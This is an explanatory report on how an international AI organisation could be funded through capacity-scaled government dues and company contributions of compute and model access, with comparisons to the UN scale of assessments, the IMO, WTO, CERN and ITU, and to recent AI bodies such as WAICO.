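# Funding a multilateral AI body through government dues and company contributions in kind

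## What would an international AI body spend money on, and where can such bodies get it?

Over the past few years, researchers, officials and company heads have proposed several new international organisations for artificial intelligence (AI). Some would report on what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. Others would set safety standards and check that developers follow them. The most ambitious would build their own AI systems or bring existing ones to countries that cannot afford them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, have both called for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. However, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, call any attempt at consolidation premature and prefer a loose network of national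 institutes, standards bodies and forums.

Proposals for international AI bodies often don't say who would pay. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) criticizes this omission and estimates what such bodies would cost. One option is to draw on both governments and companies. Governments would pay compulsory dues scaled to their ability to develop and run AI (their "AI capacity"). Companies would contribute resources they already have: computing power ("compute"), access to their AI models for study and testing, or staff time. In return, companies would get research access, such as early results or contact with the body's scientists. Whether this could work depends on what the body has to buy and how reliable each kind of income would be in a bad year.

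### Where the money comes from

UN agencies sort their income into common categories defined in the UN Chief Executives Board's *Data Standards for United Nations System-Wide Reporting of Financial Data* (2021). These categories also work well enough for an AI body.

By signing a treaty, member states commit to paying fixed amounts called assessed contributions, or dues. An agreed formula determines each member's share, and the organisation's governing body approves the resulting scale (UN Chief Executives Board, 2024). A member cannot reduce its own bill, but it can pay late or withhold the money. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026) describes a diplomatic note in which the United States offered to pay a large part of what it owed the UN for 2026, but only if the Secretary-General carried out nine reforms.

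A voluntary contribution is money that a government, company or foundation chooses to give. The donor fixes the amount and can stop giving. The organisation decides how to spend the money unless the donor earmarks it for a purpose, which can be broad (a fund for a theme, from which the agency picks the projects) or narrow (one named project). Curl notes that some governments forbid the use of their money in countries they have sanctioned.

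The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and which many people take as the template for an AI panel, shows the risk of relying on voluntary contributions. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the United States gave the IPCC an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden and nothing under President Trump. The IPCC (2026) reported to its member governments that it spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million in contributions. It expects normal operations to cost 8.8 million francs in 2026, 9.8 million in 2027 and 7.6 million in 2028. If contributions stay at the 2025 level, its reserve of 14.7 million francs will fall to 9.7 million after one year and 3.7 million after two, and will run out by the end of 2028. The panel could survive on that income if it moved every meeting online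 and stopped translating its reports. Its chair, Jim Skea, said he had no "existential angst" about the funding, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. A handful of governments could cover the shortfall, but none has yet done so.

Contributions in kind are goods, services or staff that a donor gives instead of money. UN accounting treats them as voluntary contributions, which may or may not be earmarked for a particular use, so the donor chooses the amount and can end the arrangement. Each organisation values them under its own accounting policies, so two organisations may record the same gift at different amounts. A company might give an AI body compute credits (prepaid entitlements to use its computers or models), lend it an engineer, or let it test an unreleased model. Such gifts are limited to particular uses even if the donor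 sets no conditions, because the body can't, for example, pay rent with credits for one firm's data centres.

Fees and sales make up the rest. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the sale of standards, by Curl's account, and the International Telecommunication Union got 20.9% of its 2024 budget from publication sales, filing fees and similar charges. The organisation sets the price, and customers choose whether to buy unless the law requires it. Curl suggests that an AI body could charge for audits. If member states required about 45 leading AI companies to undergo a yearly audit at roughly $200,000 each, the fees would total $9 million (he rounds up to $10 million). That would help, but on his estimates it would cover less than a fifth of the cost of even the cheapest body that enforces standards. It would also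 require action by dozens of legislatures, or at least by the few that govern those companies.

| Income | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it | UN system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Members jointly, by formula | No member by right; any member in practice, by not paying | $13.8 billion |
| Voluntary, without earmark | Donor | Donor | $5.3 billion |
| Voluntary, with earmark | Donor, who also sets the purpose | Donor | $41.4 billion |
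| In kind | Donor; the recipient's accounts set the recorded value | Donor | Within the two voluntary rows |
| Fees, sales and other income | Mostly the organisation | Customers, unless a law binds them | $5.3 billion |

The dollar figures come from *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* (Tamonan, 2026), which puts the UN system's total income for 2024 at $68.3 billion (the rows add up to about $2.5 billion less). Donors earmarked about three-fifths of the income. Dues, the only income that members are legally required to pay, made up a fifth.

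### What each function would cost

Curl collected the recent annual budgets of 20 international organisations and sorted them by function. His six categories come from *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by the AI researchers Maas and Villalobos that distinguishes seven models of AI organisation. For each category, he gives a probable range for the annual cost of an AI body with that function.

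| Function | Estimated cost per year | Comparison | What would differ for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | IPCC, about $10 million | More frequent reports; experts would need pay |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | National AI safety institutes: UK about $132 million, US $10 million | Countries may refuse to hand over decisions, whatever the budget |
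| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | IAEA | Many developers, where only a few states build nuclear weapons |
| Managing systemic risk and crises | $100 million–1 billion | World Health Organization | Harms cut across sectors, so existing bodies should get part of the money |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Industry bids for the same chips and people |
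| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | Gavi and the Global Fund, which pay for vaccines and medicines | No vaccines to buy, but some regions lack reliable internet |

Every range spans a factor of ten, so the estimates give only an order of magnitude. Curl himself calls the budgets of existing organisations "imperfect proxies". A budget shows what members were willing to pay, which may be more or less than the job requires, and it leaves out whatever the organisation gets for free. For example, the latest IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), and those authors volunteer their time. If an AI panel of the same size paid each author for a quarter of a $150,000 post, the wage bill would be about $8.8 million a year, roughly equal to the IPCC's entire budget. Curl expects an AI panel to need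 paid experts because climate scientists already describe the volunteer model as unsustainable, and their reports come out only every five to seven years.

More recent figures support the low end of Curl's cost scale better than the high end. The IPCC's planned spending for 2026 is still close to the $10 million that Curl used. The closest AI equivalent to a benefit-sharing body is Current AI, a foundation that makes grants for public-interest AI projects. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reported a starting endowment of $400 million and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Meeting that goal would provide an average of $500 million a year, half of Curl's minimum. A foundation can trim its programme to fit its income, but an organisation with obligations to every member would find that harder.

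The proxies are least helpful for estimating the cost of compute, for which Curl gives two figures from 2024. The National AI Research Resource, a US programme for researchers, had an estimated budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory outside the big companies, spent $30 million a year on computing. Both figures are well below $1 billion, the bottom of his range for joint research, so the range seems to reflect what governments spend on large scientific collaborations in general rather than the cost of AI research. Even the top of the range, $10 billion, would not match industry spending. Technology companies were then planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and a body that spent all $10 billion on them would be spending only a twentieth of $200 billion. Curl concludes that matching the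 private sector may be impossible but that useful research can still be done outside it. That conclusion seems more reliable than the two cost figures, which are now two years old and too dated to base a budget on in such a fast-changing market.

### Why the function decides the mix

If 100 member states split the bill equally, a body that builds scientific consensus would cost each of them between $50,000 and $500,000 a year, by Curl's estimates. Joint research would cost each between $10 million and $100 million, which many governments could not afford and others would refuse to pay.

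Dues can therefore fund a body that writes reports, if its members are willing to commit to paying them. Such a body needs little compute. The IPCC spends most of its trust fund on bringing delegates from developing countries and economies in transition to its meetings, and donated compute credits can't pay for travel. The UN already has a body of this type for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel produces an annual report from existing research and has no power to make or enforce rules.

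Training advanced models, by contrast, is expensive. Kerry and colleagues observe that, up to the end of 2024, only a small number of countries and large technology companies had the money and data to develop the general-purpose models on which other AI products build. The UN panel has since reached a similar view. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* reported the panel's assessment that developing advanced AI is increasingly beyond individual states and requires coalitions that pool capital, compute, energy, data and talent. An international body that wanted to train such models would have to raise dues on a scale closer to a space programme's than to a climate panel's, or ask for compute from the companies that own it. Ho and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describe a cheaper option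 for bodies that aim to spread AI, which is a partnership that contracts with developers for access to their models, much as Gavi negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines. Such a body would need less money but would depend on its suppliers.

Testing models costs far less than training them. The tester needs enough compute to run existing models and adjust them, and the US AI safety institute, which focused on such evaluations, had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. The tester also needs access to the models, which dues do not buy. Ho and colleagues list getting this access as a main obstacle for any international safety research project. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, since a rival could use the access to train a competing model. Unless governments compel them, companies decide which models an outsider sees, how deeply and for how long. Even if dues covered all its salaries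 and rent, a testing body could be unable to work without the goodwill of the firms whose products it examines. Curl's rule that core functions should survive the loss of every voluntary contribution is therefore very hard for such a body to meet, though easy for a panel that writes reports.

A conflict of interest arises when a second interest, such as keeping a donor, could distort a duty, such as judging that donor's product. Even a body that only writes reports can face one. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, which are part of the industry the panel assesses.

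## Who has proposed this model, and how are today's AI bodies paid for?

Researchers and think tanks have published several plans for funding an international AI body, but none of the five described below appears to combine dues scaled to a country's AI capacity with company contributions in kind. Some focus on what governments would pay, and others allow private money. The AI bodies that governments have set up or are planning rely mainly on donations. The main exception may be the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new treaty organisation led by China, but its funding rules are unclear.

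### Plans for research institutes

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that the United States and its allies create a joint research institute. In a 2022 Stanford University paper, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues turned the recommendation into a blueprint for a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI). It would run a laboratory at an American university. Member governments would jointly fund the institute under a founding agreement, with the US National Science Foundation as the "primary anchor".

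The blueprint's summary gives neither a total cost nor a formula for dividing it. The institute would be much smaller than CERN, whose largest machine cost an estimated $4.75 billion to build. The plan provides for partnerships with industry, but the summary lists only governments as funders. The plan relies on one national agency as the anchor funder, so the institute could lose its main source of income if the US Congress cut that agency's budget, even if every other member paid in full.

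The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a far larger institute. Its "CERN for AI" would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or €10–11.7 billion a year, and would accept private co-funding from investors that pass a screening. If private investors covered a quarter of the cost, governments would still have to provide at least €7.5 billion a year, which is more than half of what the whole UN system received in dues in 2024. Investors that pass the screening wouldn't be obliged to contribute, so governments would have to cover any shortfall or accept a smaller institute.

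A blueprint hosted by the University of Oxford in November 2025 addresses "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China that have substantial AI resources but can't individually match either one. Dues scaled to AI capacity might work better for such a group than for a global body. Its members would be closer in AI capacity, so no single country would have to pay most of the bill. But the group would lack the two richest potential members.

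The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published a paper proposing to start with an interim institute funded by philanthropy. Foundations can pay for staff and offices while governments negotiate a treaty, which often takes years. But governments that have had the institute's work for free may later see little reason to pay for it, and the institute would meanwhile depend on donors who can stop giving.

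### Curl's five principles

Curl offers five principles for funding whichever kind of organisation governments choose, but he doesn't design a particular body. He notes that some proposals would cost more than $100 billion in total.

| Proposal | Cost | Government money | Company money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRI | No figure in the summary | Joint funding by members, anchored by a US agency | Partnerships with industry; no company funding in the summary |
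| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | Public money alongside private | Co-funding, after screening |
| Curl | $5 million to $10 billion a year, depending on function | Dues based on a measure that fits the function, with a cap | Fees for audits, if members' laws require them |

Curl's first principle is that dues should align members' interests with the organisation's. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, bases each member's dues on the tonnage of its merchant fleet. The World Trade Organization uses each member's share of trade. In both cases, the countries that benefit most pay most. Curl suggests that a joint AI research body could charge members according to how many researchers they have or how many papers they publish.

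He illustrates this with CERN, where Italians make up 16.1% of personnel and Germans 9.3%. If members of a body with a $1 billion budget paid in those proportions, Italy would pay $161 million and Germany, despite its larger economy, would pay $93 million.

The example measures how much each country uses the organisation, which can differ greatly from its AI capacity. A country whose best AI researchers all work for companies at home has a great deal of capacity, but it would pay almost nothing under a formula that counted only the body's own staff. If the formula counted all AI researchers in the country, its bill would be one of the largest.

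The right formula depends on what the body does. Charging by use is reasonable for a shared laboratory but not for a body that brings AI to poor countries, because the countries that received the most help would owe the most. A body that tests advanced models has a good case for charging by capacity, since most of its work would come from the few countries where the leading developers are based. Curl allows for these differences by asking only for criteria "relevant to the organization's function".

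Any such formula also gives members a reason to manipulate the figures. Curl therefore wants a cap on each member's dues and hiring on merit. He also suggests separating dues from voting rights, as CERN does by giving each member one vote regardless of what it pays. This would help developing countries, but it could make the governments with the largest dues harder to persuade. A country that pays a fifth of the budget and has one vote among 100 may ask for some other kind of control before it joins.

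Under the second principle, Curl wants flexibility for members that can't pay their dues and penalties for those that refuse. In 2011, during its debt crisis, Greece had to choose between funding its own research institutes and paying its CERN dues. CERN temporarily suspended the dues and let Greece remain a member. An organisation needs financial reserves to make such an exception.

For members that can pay but refuse, he points to the UN, which suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023, and to the International Telecommunication Union, which pauses technical assistance. An AI body could withhold reports, computing resources, model tests or emergency help. Some of these penalties look unwise. If a dangerous AI system is spreading across borders, refusing to help one country over an unpaid bill also puts its neighbours at risk. Withholding compute or a seat at meetings would do less damage, although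 a rich country with plenty of its own compute would hardly notice losing access to the body's.

Many existing organisations would fail the third principle, that core functions should survive the loss of all voluntary contributions. The World Health Organization (WHO) gets over 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions, and the International Organization for Migration got 95% of its 2024 budget that way. Curl reports that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus pandemic an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. That motive is difficult to prove, but his broader argument doesn't depend on it. An AI body is likely to make decisions that anger the United States or China, and it would be unwise to let either of them shut down its main work by withdrawing a donation.

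He considers voluntary contributions acceptable for peripheral work such as one-off reports. By the same logic, a testing body could use donated computing power for extra tests but would have to pay for the computing power its regular tests need.

Fourth, Curl wants formal rules for earmarked contributions. Earmarks create paperwork and let donors steer an organisation without going through its governing body. He adopts three rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas: require a minimum number of donors for each project, limit the share of a programme's budget that any one donor can provide, and decide in advance which restrictions are acceptable. For example, a donor could ask that its money go to vaccines but couldn't insist on vaccines made in its own country.

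Curl focuses mainly on government donors, but the rules can also apply to companies. If a testing programme costs $10 million a year and no donor may provide more than 25%, one company can give at most $2.5 million a year, whether in money or in compute credits. Several cloud providers could together supply the computing power, but only the developer of an unreleased model can give access to it. A rule that requires several donors would therefore either block tests of that model or need an exception.

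The fifth principle is that the body should earn some of its own income, for example through audit fees. Curl says such income rarely covers all of an organisation's costs. He mentions one exception, the US Federal Reserve, which funds itself from the interest on its assets, but no AI body is likely to own assets on that scale.

The five principles cover the government half of the model in some detail. Companies appear mostly as customers who pay for audits. Curl doesn't discuss donated compute, borrowed engineers or access to models, or what a company might want in return.

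### The UN panel and the proposed Global Fund

The UN's scientific panel on AI collects no dues of its own. The UN General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025, so it has no separate membership to bill. Its money has to come from the UN's regular budget, which members fund through their dues, or from voluntary contributions. If the panel relies on the regular budget, its funding can suffer when a large member withholds its UN dues, even if that member has no objection to the panel's work.

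The UN has also tried to raise money to help developing countries build and use AI. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that advised the Secretary-General, recommended a Global Fund on AI. In the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, member states then asked for a study of "innovative voluntary financing options" for this kind of help, to be developed in consultation with potential contributors. Because the options had to be voluntary, the request excluded dues.

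The resulting report by the Secretary-General, United Nations document A/79/966, compares the funding needed with the funding available and gives options for filling the gap. The options are all voluntary, as member states had asked, and are meant to complement the UN's existing funds.

In February 2026 Guterres gave the Global Fund a target of $3 billion. The money would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries, according to the text of his speech in the Daily Tribune (2026). He said the target was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, which implies revenue above $300 billion. The comparison shows that the industry could afford the fund, but not which companies should pay or how much each would owe.

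The $3 billion target would provide $600 million a year if spread over five years. If Current AI also met its goal, which averages $500 million a year, the combined $1.1 billion a year would be just above the bottom of Curl's range for an organisation that shares the benefits of AI.

The fund has made little visible progress. In July 2026 the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was still asking governments to establish it (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). It is unclear what became of the recommendations on the fund that were due that month. In late November the UN's news service still described the fund as one Guterres "has proposed", in a report carried by allAfrica (*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep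 pushing for it.

Current AI started faster. Its first backers were France, technology companies and philanthropies, which shows that governments and companies are willing to fund the same AI institution. However, those backers chose what to give, so the foundation did not need dozens of governments to agree on a formula, which is the hardest part of the model with compulsory dues.

### WAICO

WAICO is the most likely of the new AI bodies to charge dues, because it rests on a treaty between governments. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post about a ministry briefing, reports that China ratified the agreement in November, when its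 Foreign Ministry put the number of founding members at 38.

The public summaries of the agreement don't mention a finance article. The most detailed one, 每经网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026, in Chinese), says the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, among other things. Because that list is incomplete, the agreement may still require members to pay. China, as host and initiator, may cover most of the early costs.

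The planned work could be fairly cheap. The same summary lists policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training, joint research and a platform that matches countries' needs with what others can supply. Joint research could become expensive, but the other activities need far less computing power than training advanced models does. Companies could also contribute in kind through the matching platform, for example if a Chinese cloud provider offered computing time to an African university. It is not clear whether WAICO would accept such offers itself or only introduce the two sides.

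WAICO's membership would make dues scaled to AI capacity very lopsided. 每经网 reported that the countries that signed later in July included Togo, Sudan, Dominica and Tanzania. None of them has an AI industry comparable to China's. If WAICO's 38 members shared a budget of $50 million and China had 90% of their combined AI capacity (the budget and the percentage are invented for illustration), China would owe $45 million and the other 37 members would owe about $135,000 each on average.

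Such a formula is affordable for the poorer members, but it leaves the organisation dependent on one government. Capping each member's share at 25% would reduce that dependence. China's bill would fall to $12.5 million, but the average for the others would rise to about $1 million, more than seven times as much. An organisation can avoid this trade-off only by recruiting more members with large AI industries.

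### The Bridgetown summit and the Manchester Compact

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on November 23, 2026. It produced a call to action for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such an appeal doesn't bind anyone to pay. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported before the summit that the organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome but expected pledges.

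Participants also proposed something more specific, that governments, businesses and philanthropies create shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Companies could contribute chips or computing time directly, so this was the idea at the summit closest to the model's company contributions in kind. A pool would still need cash for electricity, buildings and technicians. Governments would be the natural source of it, but the reported proposal doesn't include a way to divide those costs among them.

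At the summit, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Testing and evaluation cost money, and many countries would be starting from very little. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. He also stressed that the framework is "not a treaty". It therefore could not by itself oblige countries to pay dues, and any shared testing programme would need a separate agreement, money from the UN's budget or donors.

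Two leaders at the summit favoured firmer obligations on companies. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI developer should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in her country. That money would be compensation for a particular harm, so it wouldn't give an international body a regular income. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. In theory, governments could also make market access depend on a financial contribution. This would be a levy, a compulsory charge set by a rule, so companies could no longer choose how much to give.

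Britain plans to seek international agreement on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan in November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact is to cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. That list does not include funding, but independent checks would require testers, computing power and access to models, and signatories would have to decide who provides them.

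## How do existing organisations set government dues, and what happens when a member does not pay?

The founders of an AI body could copy one of several existing methods for dividing dues. The UN charges members by national income. Organisations that deal with a single activity, such as shipping or trade, often charge by each member's share of it, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lets governments choose how much to pay. These methods determine what each member owes, but they don't ensure that members pay. The UN has a very detailed formula and still nearly ran out of cash in December 2025, mainly because its largest contributor had not paid.

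### How the UN divides its bill

The General Assembly adopts a new scale every three years. The current one, in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), covers 2025 to 2027 and follows the principle that members should pay roughly what they can afford. An expert group, the Committee on Contributions, calculates the shares in five steps:

1. It converts each member's gross national income into dollars, usually at market exchange rates, and averages it over three years and, separately, over six. It runs the remaining steps on both averages and takes the mean of the two results.
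2. For members below the World Bank's high-income line, it deducts 12.5% of their foreign debt from their income, as if they were repaying the debt over eight years.
3. It gives a discount to members whose income per head is below the average for all members. The discount is 80% × (1 − income per head ÷ average). Members above the average make up the difference.
4. It raises every share below 0.001% to that floor, and it charges no country in the UN's "least developed" category more than 0.01%.
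5. It cuts any share above 22% to that ceiling and spreads the excess over other members.

The discounts can be large. Suppose a country has 100 million people, a national income of $320 billion and foreign debt of $160 billion (all these figures are invented). The committee deducts $20 billion for debt, which leaves $300 billion, or $3,000 per head. If the average for all members is $12,000, the country is 75% below it and gets a 60% discount, so only $120 billion of its income counts. If the members' incomes add up to $100 trillion, its share falls from 0.32% to about 0.12%, and its bill for 2026 falls from about $11 million to about $4 million.

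The next table applies the ten largest shares to the UN's regular budget for 2026, which the research institute IISD puts at $3,450,426,300. Actual bills are a little lower because the UN taxes its employees' pay internally and credits most of the proceeds to members. These credits totalled $258 million in 2025, according to the UN.

| Member | Share, 2025–2027 | Dues for 2026, before credits |
|---|---|---|
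| United States | 22.000% | $759 million |
| China | 20.004% | $690 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | $239 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | $196 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $138 million |
| France | 3.858% | $133 million |
| Italy | 2.813% | $97 million |
| Canada | 2.543% | $88 million |
| South Korea | 2.349% | $81 million |
| Russia | 2.094% | $72 million |

These ten countries owe 72% of the budget, and the other 183 members owe the rest. Twenty-eight members pay the floor, about $34,500 each and less than $1 million in total. Because of the special ceiling for least developed countries, Bangladesh, with about 170 million people, pays 0.010%, while Sri Lanka, which has about an eighth as many people but isn't in the category, pays 0.038%.

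The longest-running dispute is over the 22% ceiling. The United States paid almost 40% of the budget in 1946. Other members agreed to lower its share to 25% in the 1970s and to 22% from 2001. The United States was the largest debtor, and before the last cut Congress had refused to release part of the arrears unless the country's share came down. Other governments had already planned their budgets for 2001, so the media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the gap that year. Because the United States is at the ceiling, Japan, Germany and other rich members pay when poorer members get bigger discounts.

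China's share has grown from about 1% in 2000 to 20%, and it could reach the ceiling in the next scale. After that, growth in China's economy would not raise its dues. Dues based on AI capacity would probably make an AI body depend even more on the same two countries.

Members also argue about the data. Long averaging periods favour countries that are growing quickly and hurt those in decline, because bills lag behind incomes. Venezuela's share was still 0.728% in 2019–2021, years after its economy had begun to collapse, and has since dropped to 0.069%. Official exchange rates can also exaggerate a country's income. The Committee on Contributions therefore decided to use price-adjusted rates for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela, according to its report to the United Nations. It also noted in the report that it could calculate the average for the low-income discount after deducting debt, which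 would lower the average slightly and give poor countries smaller discounts.

The UN General Assembly adopted the current scale by 157 votes to 5, with two abstentions, and asked the committee to review the method by late 2027. The scale has flaws, but almost every government has already accepted it, so a new AI body could avoid years of negotiation by adopting it with a few adjustments for states that don't join.

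### Charging by activity

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) bases most of each member's dues on the tonnage of its registered ships and a smaller part on its ability to pay. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register much of the world's shipping, so they are among the IMO's largest contributors, although they owe only 0.086%, 0.001% and 0.001% of the UN's budget respectively. They can afford their IMO dues because shipowners pay them registration fees, so in effect the shipping industry funds part of its regulator through governments.

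Tonnage is easy to check, since every merchant ship has a registry. However, it measures where owners register ships rather than who owns or profits from them. Greek owners control one of the largest fleets in the world and register much of it abroad, which lowers Greece's dues. A shipowner can also move a vessel to another flag fairly quickly, and the dues move with it. Critics such as Transparency International have complained that a few open registries, some run by private companies, have too much influence over shipping rules. Because dues rise with fleet size, it is hard to separate the influence of one from the other.

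At the World Trade Organization (WTO), dues follow each member's share of world trade in goods, services and intellectual property, averaged over five years. The minimum share is 0.015%, fifteen times the UN's minimum percentage. On a budget of about 205 million Swiss francs, that is roughly 31,000 francs, which is close to the amount the UN's lowest-paying members owe. Countries with large domestic markets pay relatively little under this formula. The United States pays about 11%, half its UN share, because much of what Americans buy is made at home. Singapore, by contrast, pays more than 2%, compared with 0.479% at the UN.

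The WTO's trade-based scale is easy to defend as fair, since the members that trade the most have the most to gain from predictable trade rules. The United States still fell behind on its WTO dues for 2024. The WTO's penalties for arrears become harsher as the debt ages. After a year, a member's representatives can't chair WTO bodies and the member stops receiving formal documents.

UN Tourism, the UN's agency for the travel industry, bases a country's dues on its economic level and the importance of tourism to it. Two countries with the same income can therefore owe different amounts if one earns much more from visitors. Using both measures keeps a poor country with a large tourism industry from paying as much as a rich one, but it makes the bill harder to explain to a finance ministry. Britain, Canada and Australia have left the agency since 2009, and the United States left in the 1990s.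 They doubted that membership was good value for money, and a different formula might not have changed that. These rich countries also had other forums for tourism policy, so they had little to lose by leaving.

Under all three scales, governments have a reason to care how the organisation defines the activity. Ships and exports have long had official statistics, which leaves limited room for argument. A newer activity without agreed statistics would cause more disputes, especially if the members with the most to pay supplied the numbers.

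### CERN and the ITU

CERN sets its members' dues according to national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the total and Italy about a tenth, nearly the reverse of what they would owe in Curl's example, where members pay for their use of the laboratory. CERN's founding convention also caps any member's share at 25%.

An income scale encourages members to use the laboratory as much as they can, because extra use doesn't raise their dues. It also leads to complaints from members that pay a lot and get little back. CERN addresses these complaints partly through its purchasing rules. It compares each member's share of industrial contracts with its share of dues, and firms from members that have received too little can win a contract by matching a slightly lower bid from elsewhere. This keeps finance ministries happier, but it complicates purchasing and may discourage some low bidders.

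Members sometimes question the cost of belonging to CERN. Britain reviewed its membership in the 1980s. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave to free money for other research, but the chancellor reversed the decision within weeks. Both countries stayed, perhaps because their physicists could not have used the same machines at any other laboratory in Europe.

The ITU, which coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, instead lets each government choose how many "contributory units" to pay. Companies that join pay separately. One unit has cost 318,000 Swiss francs a year for many years. The United States and Japan have each chosen 30 units, or 9.54 million francs. The poorest countries can choose a sixteenth of a unit, or just under 20,000 francs. The largest contribution is thus 480 times the smallest, compared with 22,000 times at the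 UN.

Letting each ITU member choose its own contribution avoids arguments over statistics. No member can claim that a formula treats it unfairly, and a government that wants prestige or influence can pay more than would be expected from its income. But each government can also leave the cost to others. China's economy is about four times the size of Japan's, but China has chosen to pay fewer contribution units. The ITU's constitution limits how fast a member can reduce its contribution, so the income is steadier than pure donations would be.

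For an AI body, the ITU system would be the easiest to negotiate and probably the worst at raising large sums. It might suit a panel that writes reports, because modest pledges from members could cover a $10 million budget. A joint laboratory that needs $1 billion would have to persuade a few governments to volunteer hundreds of millions each, and each government would want to know beforehand what the others were giving.

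### Losing the vote

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception if the member failed to pay for reasons beyond its control, and did so for many years for Somalia, among others. The rule doesn't affect votes in the Security Council.

A two-year limit on arrears lets a member fall far behind without losing its vote. A member whose dues are $10 million a year can pay nothing for two years before it reaches the limit. It can then keep its vote by paying just enough to bring its debt below $20 million, and stay almost two years behind indefinitely.

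The threat of losing its vote in the General Assembly may have led the United States to pay part of its UN debt in September 2026. In May it owed $2.04 billion to the regular budget, $2.2 billion for peacekeeping and $44 million for UN tribunals, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, a Reuters report. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, warned in August that the country would probably lose its vote in January without further payments. In September it paid $725 million towards the regular budget. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, quoted a UN spokesman as saying that $1.312 billion remained unpaid but that the country no longer risked losing its vote in 2027. Washington didn't give a reason for the payment, and President Trump's upcoming address to the Assembly may also have prompted it.

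Washington also says it owes much less than the UN's figure, and it refuses on policy grounds to pay about $153 million, including money for the UN Human Rights Council. ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026) gives a higher total than the UN does. An organisation can at least publish one agreed account of what each member owes, even if it can't stop a government from objecting to its programmes.

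Smaller countries do lose their votes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in January that Venezuela owed $38 million and could no longer vote in the Assembly. The debt is about 16 times Venezuela's 2026 dues, largely because it dates from years when the country's share was much higher. A country in that position would have to pay many years' worth of current dues to regain its vote. The Assembly encourages members to agree to multi-year payment plans, which seem more likely to bring in money than waiting for one large payment.

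Applying Article 19 to a great power is much harder. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping operations that they considered illegal. By late 1964 the Soviet Union's arrears had passed the two-year limit, and the United States wanted the Assembly to enforce the rule. Other members feared that the Soviet Union would leave. The Assembly avoided a decision by conducting almost the whole session without formal votes, and in 1965 the United States stopped pressing for enforcement.

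UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, did apply its version of the rule to the United States. American law forbids payments to UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member, so the United States stopped paying when UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011. UNESCO lost 22% of its dues. The United States lost its vote in 2013 but still didn't pay, because its own law prohibited payment. It left at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023 with a plan to repay about $619 million, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

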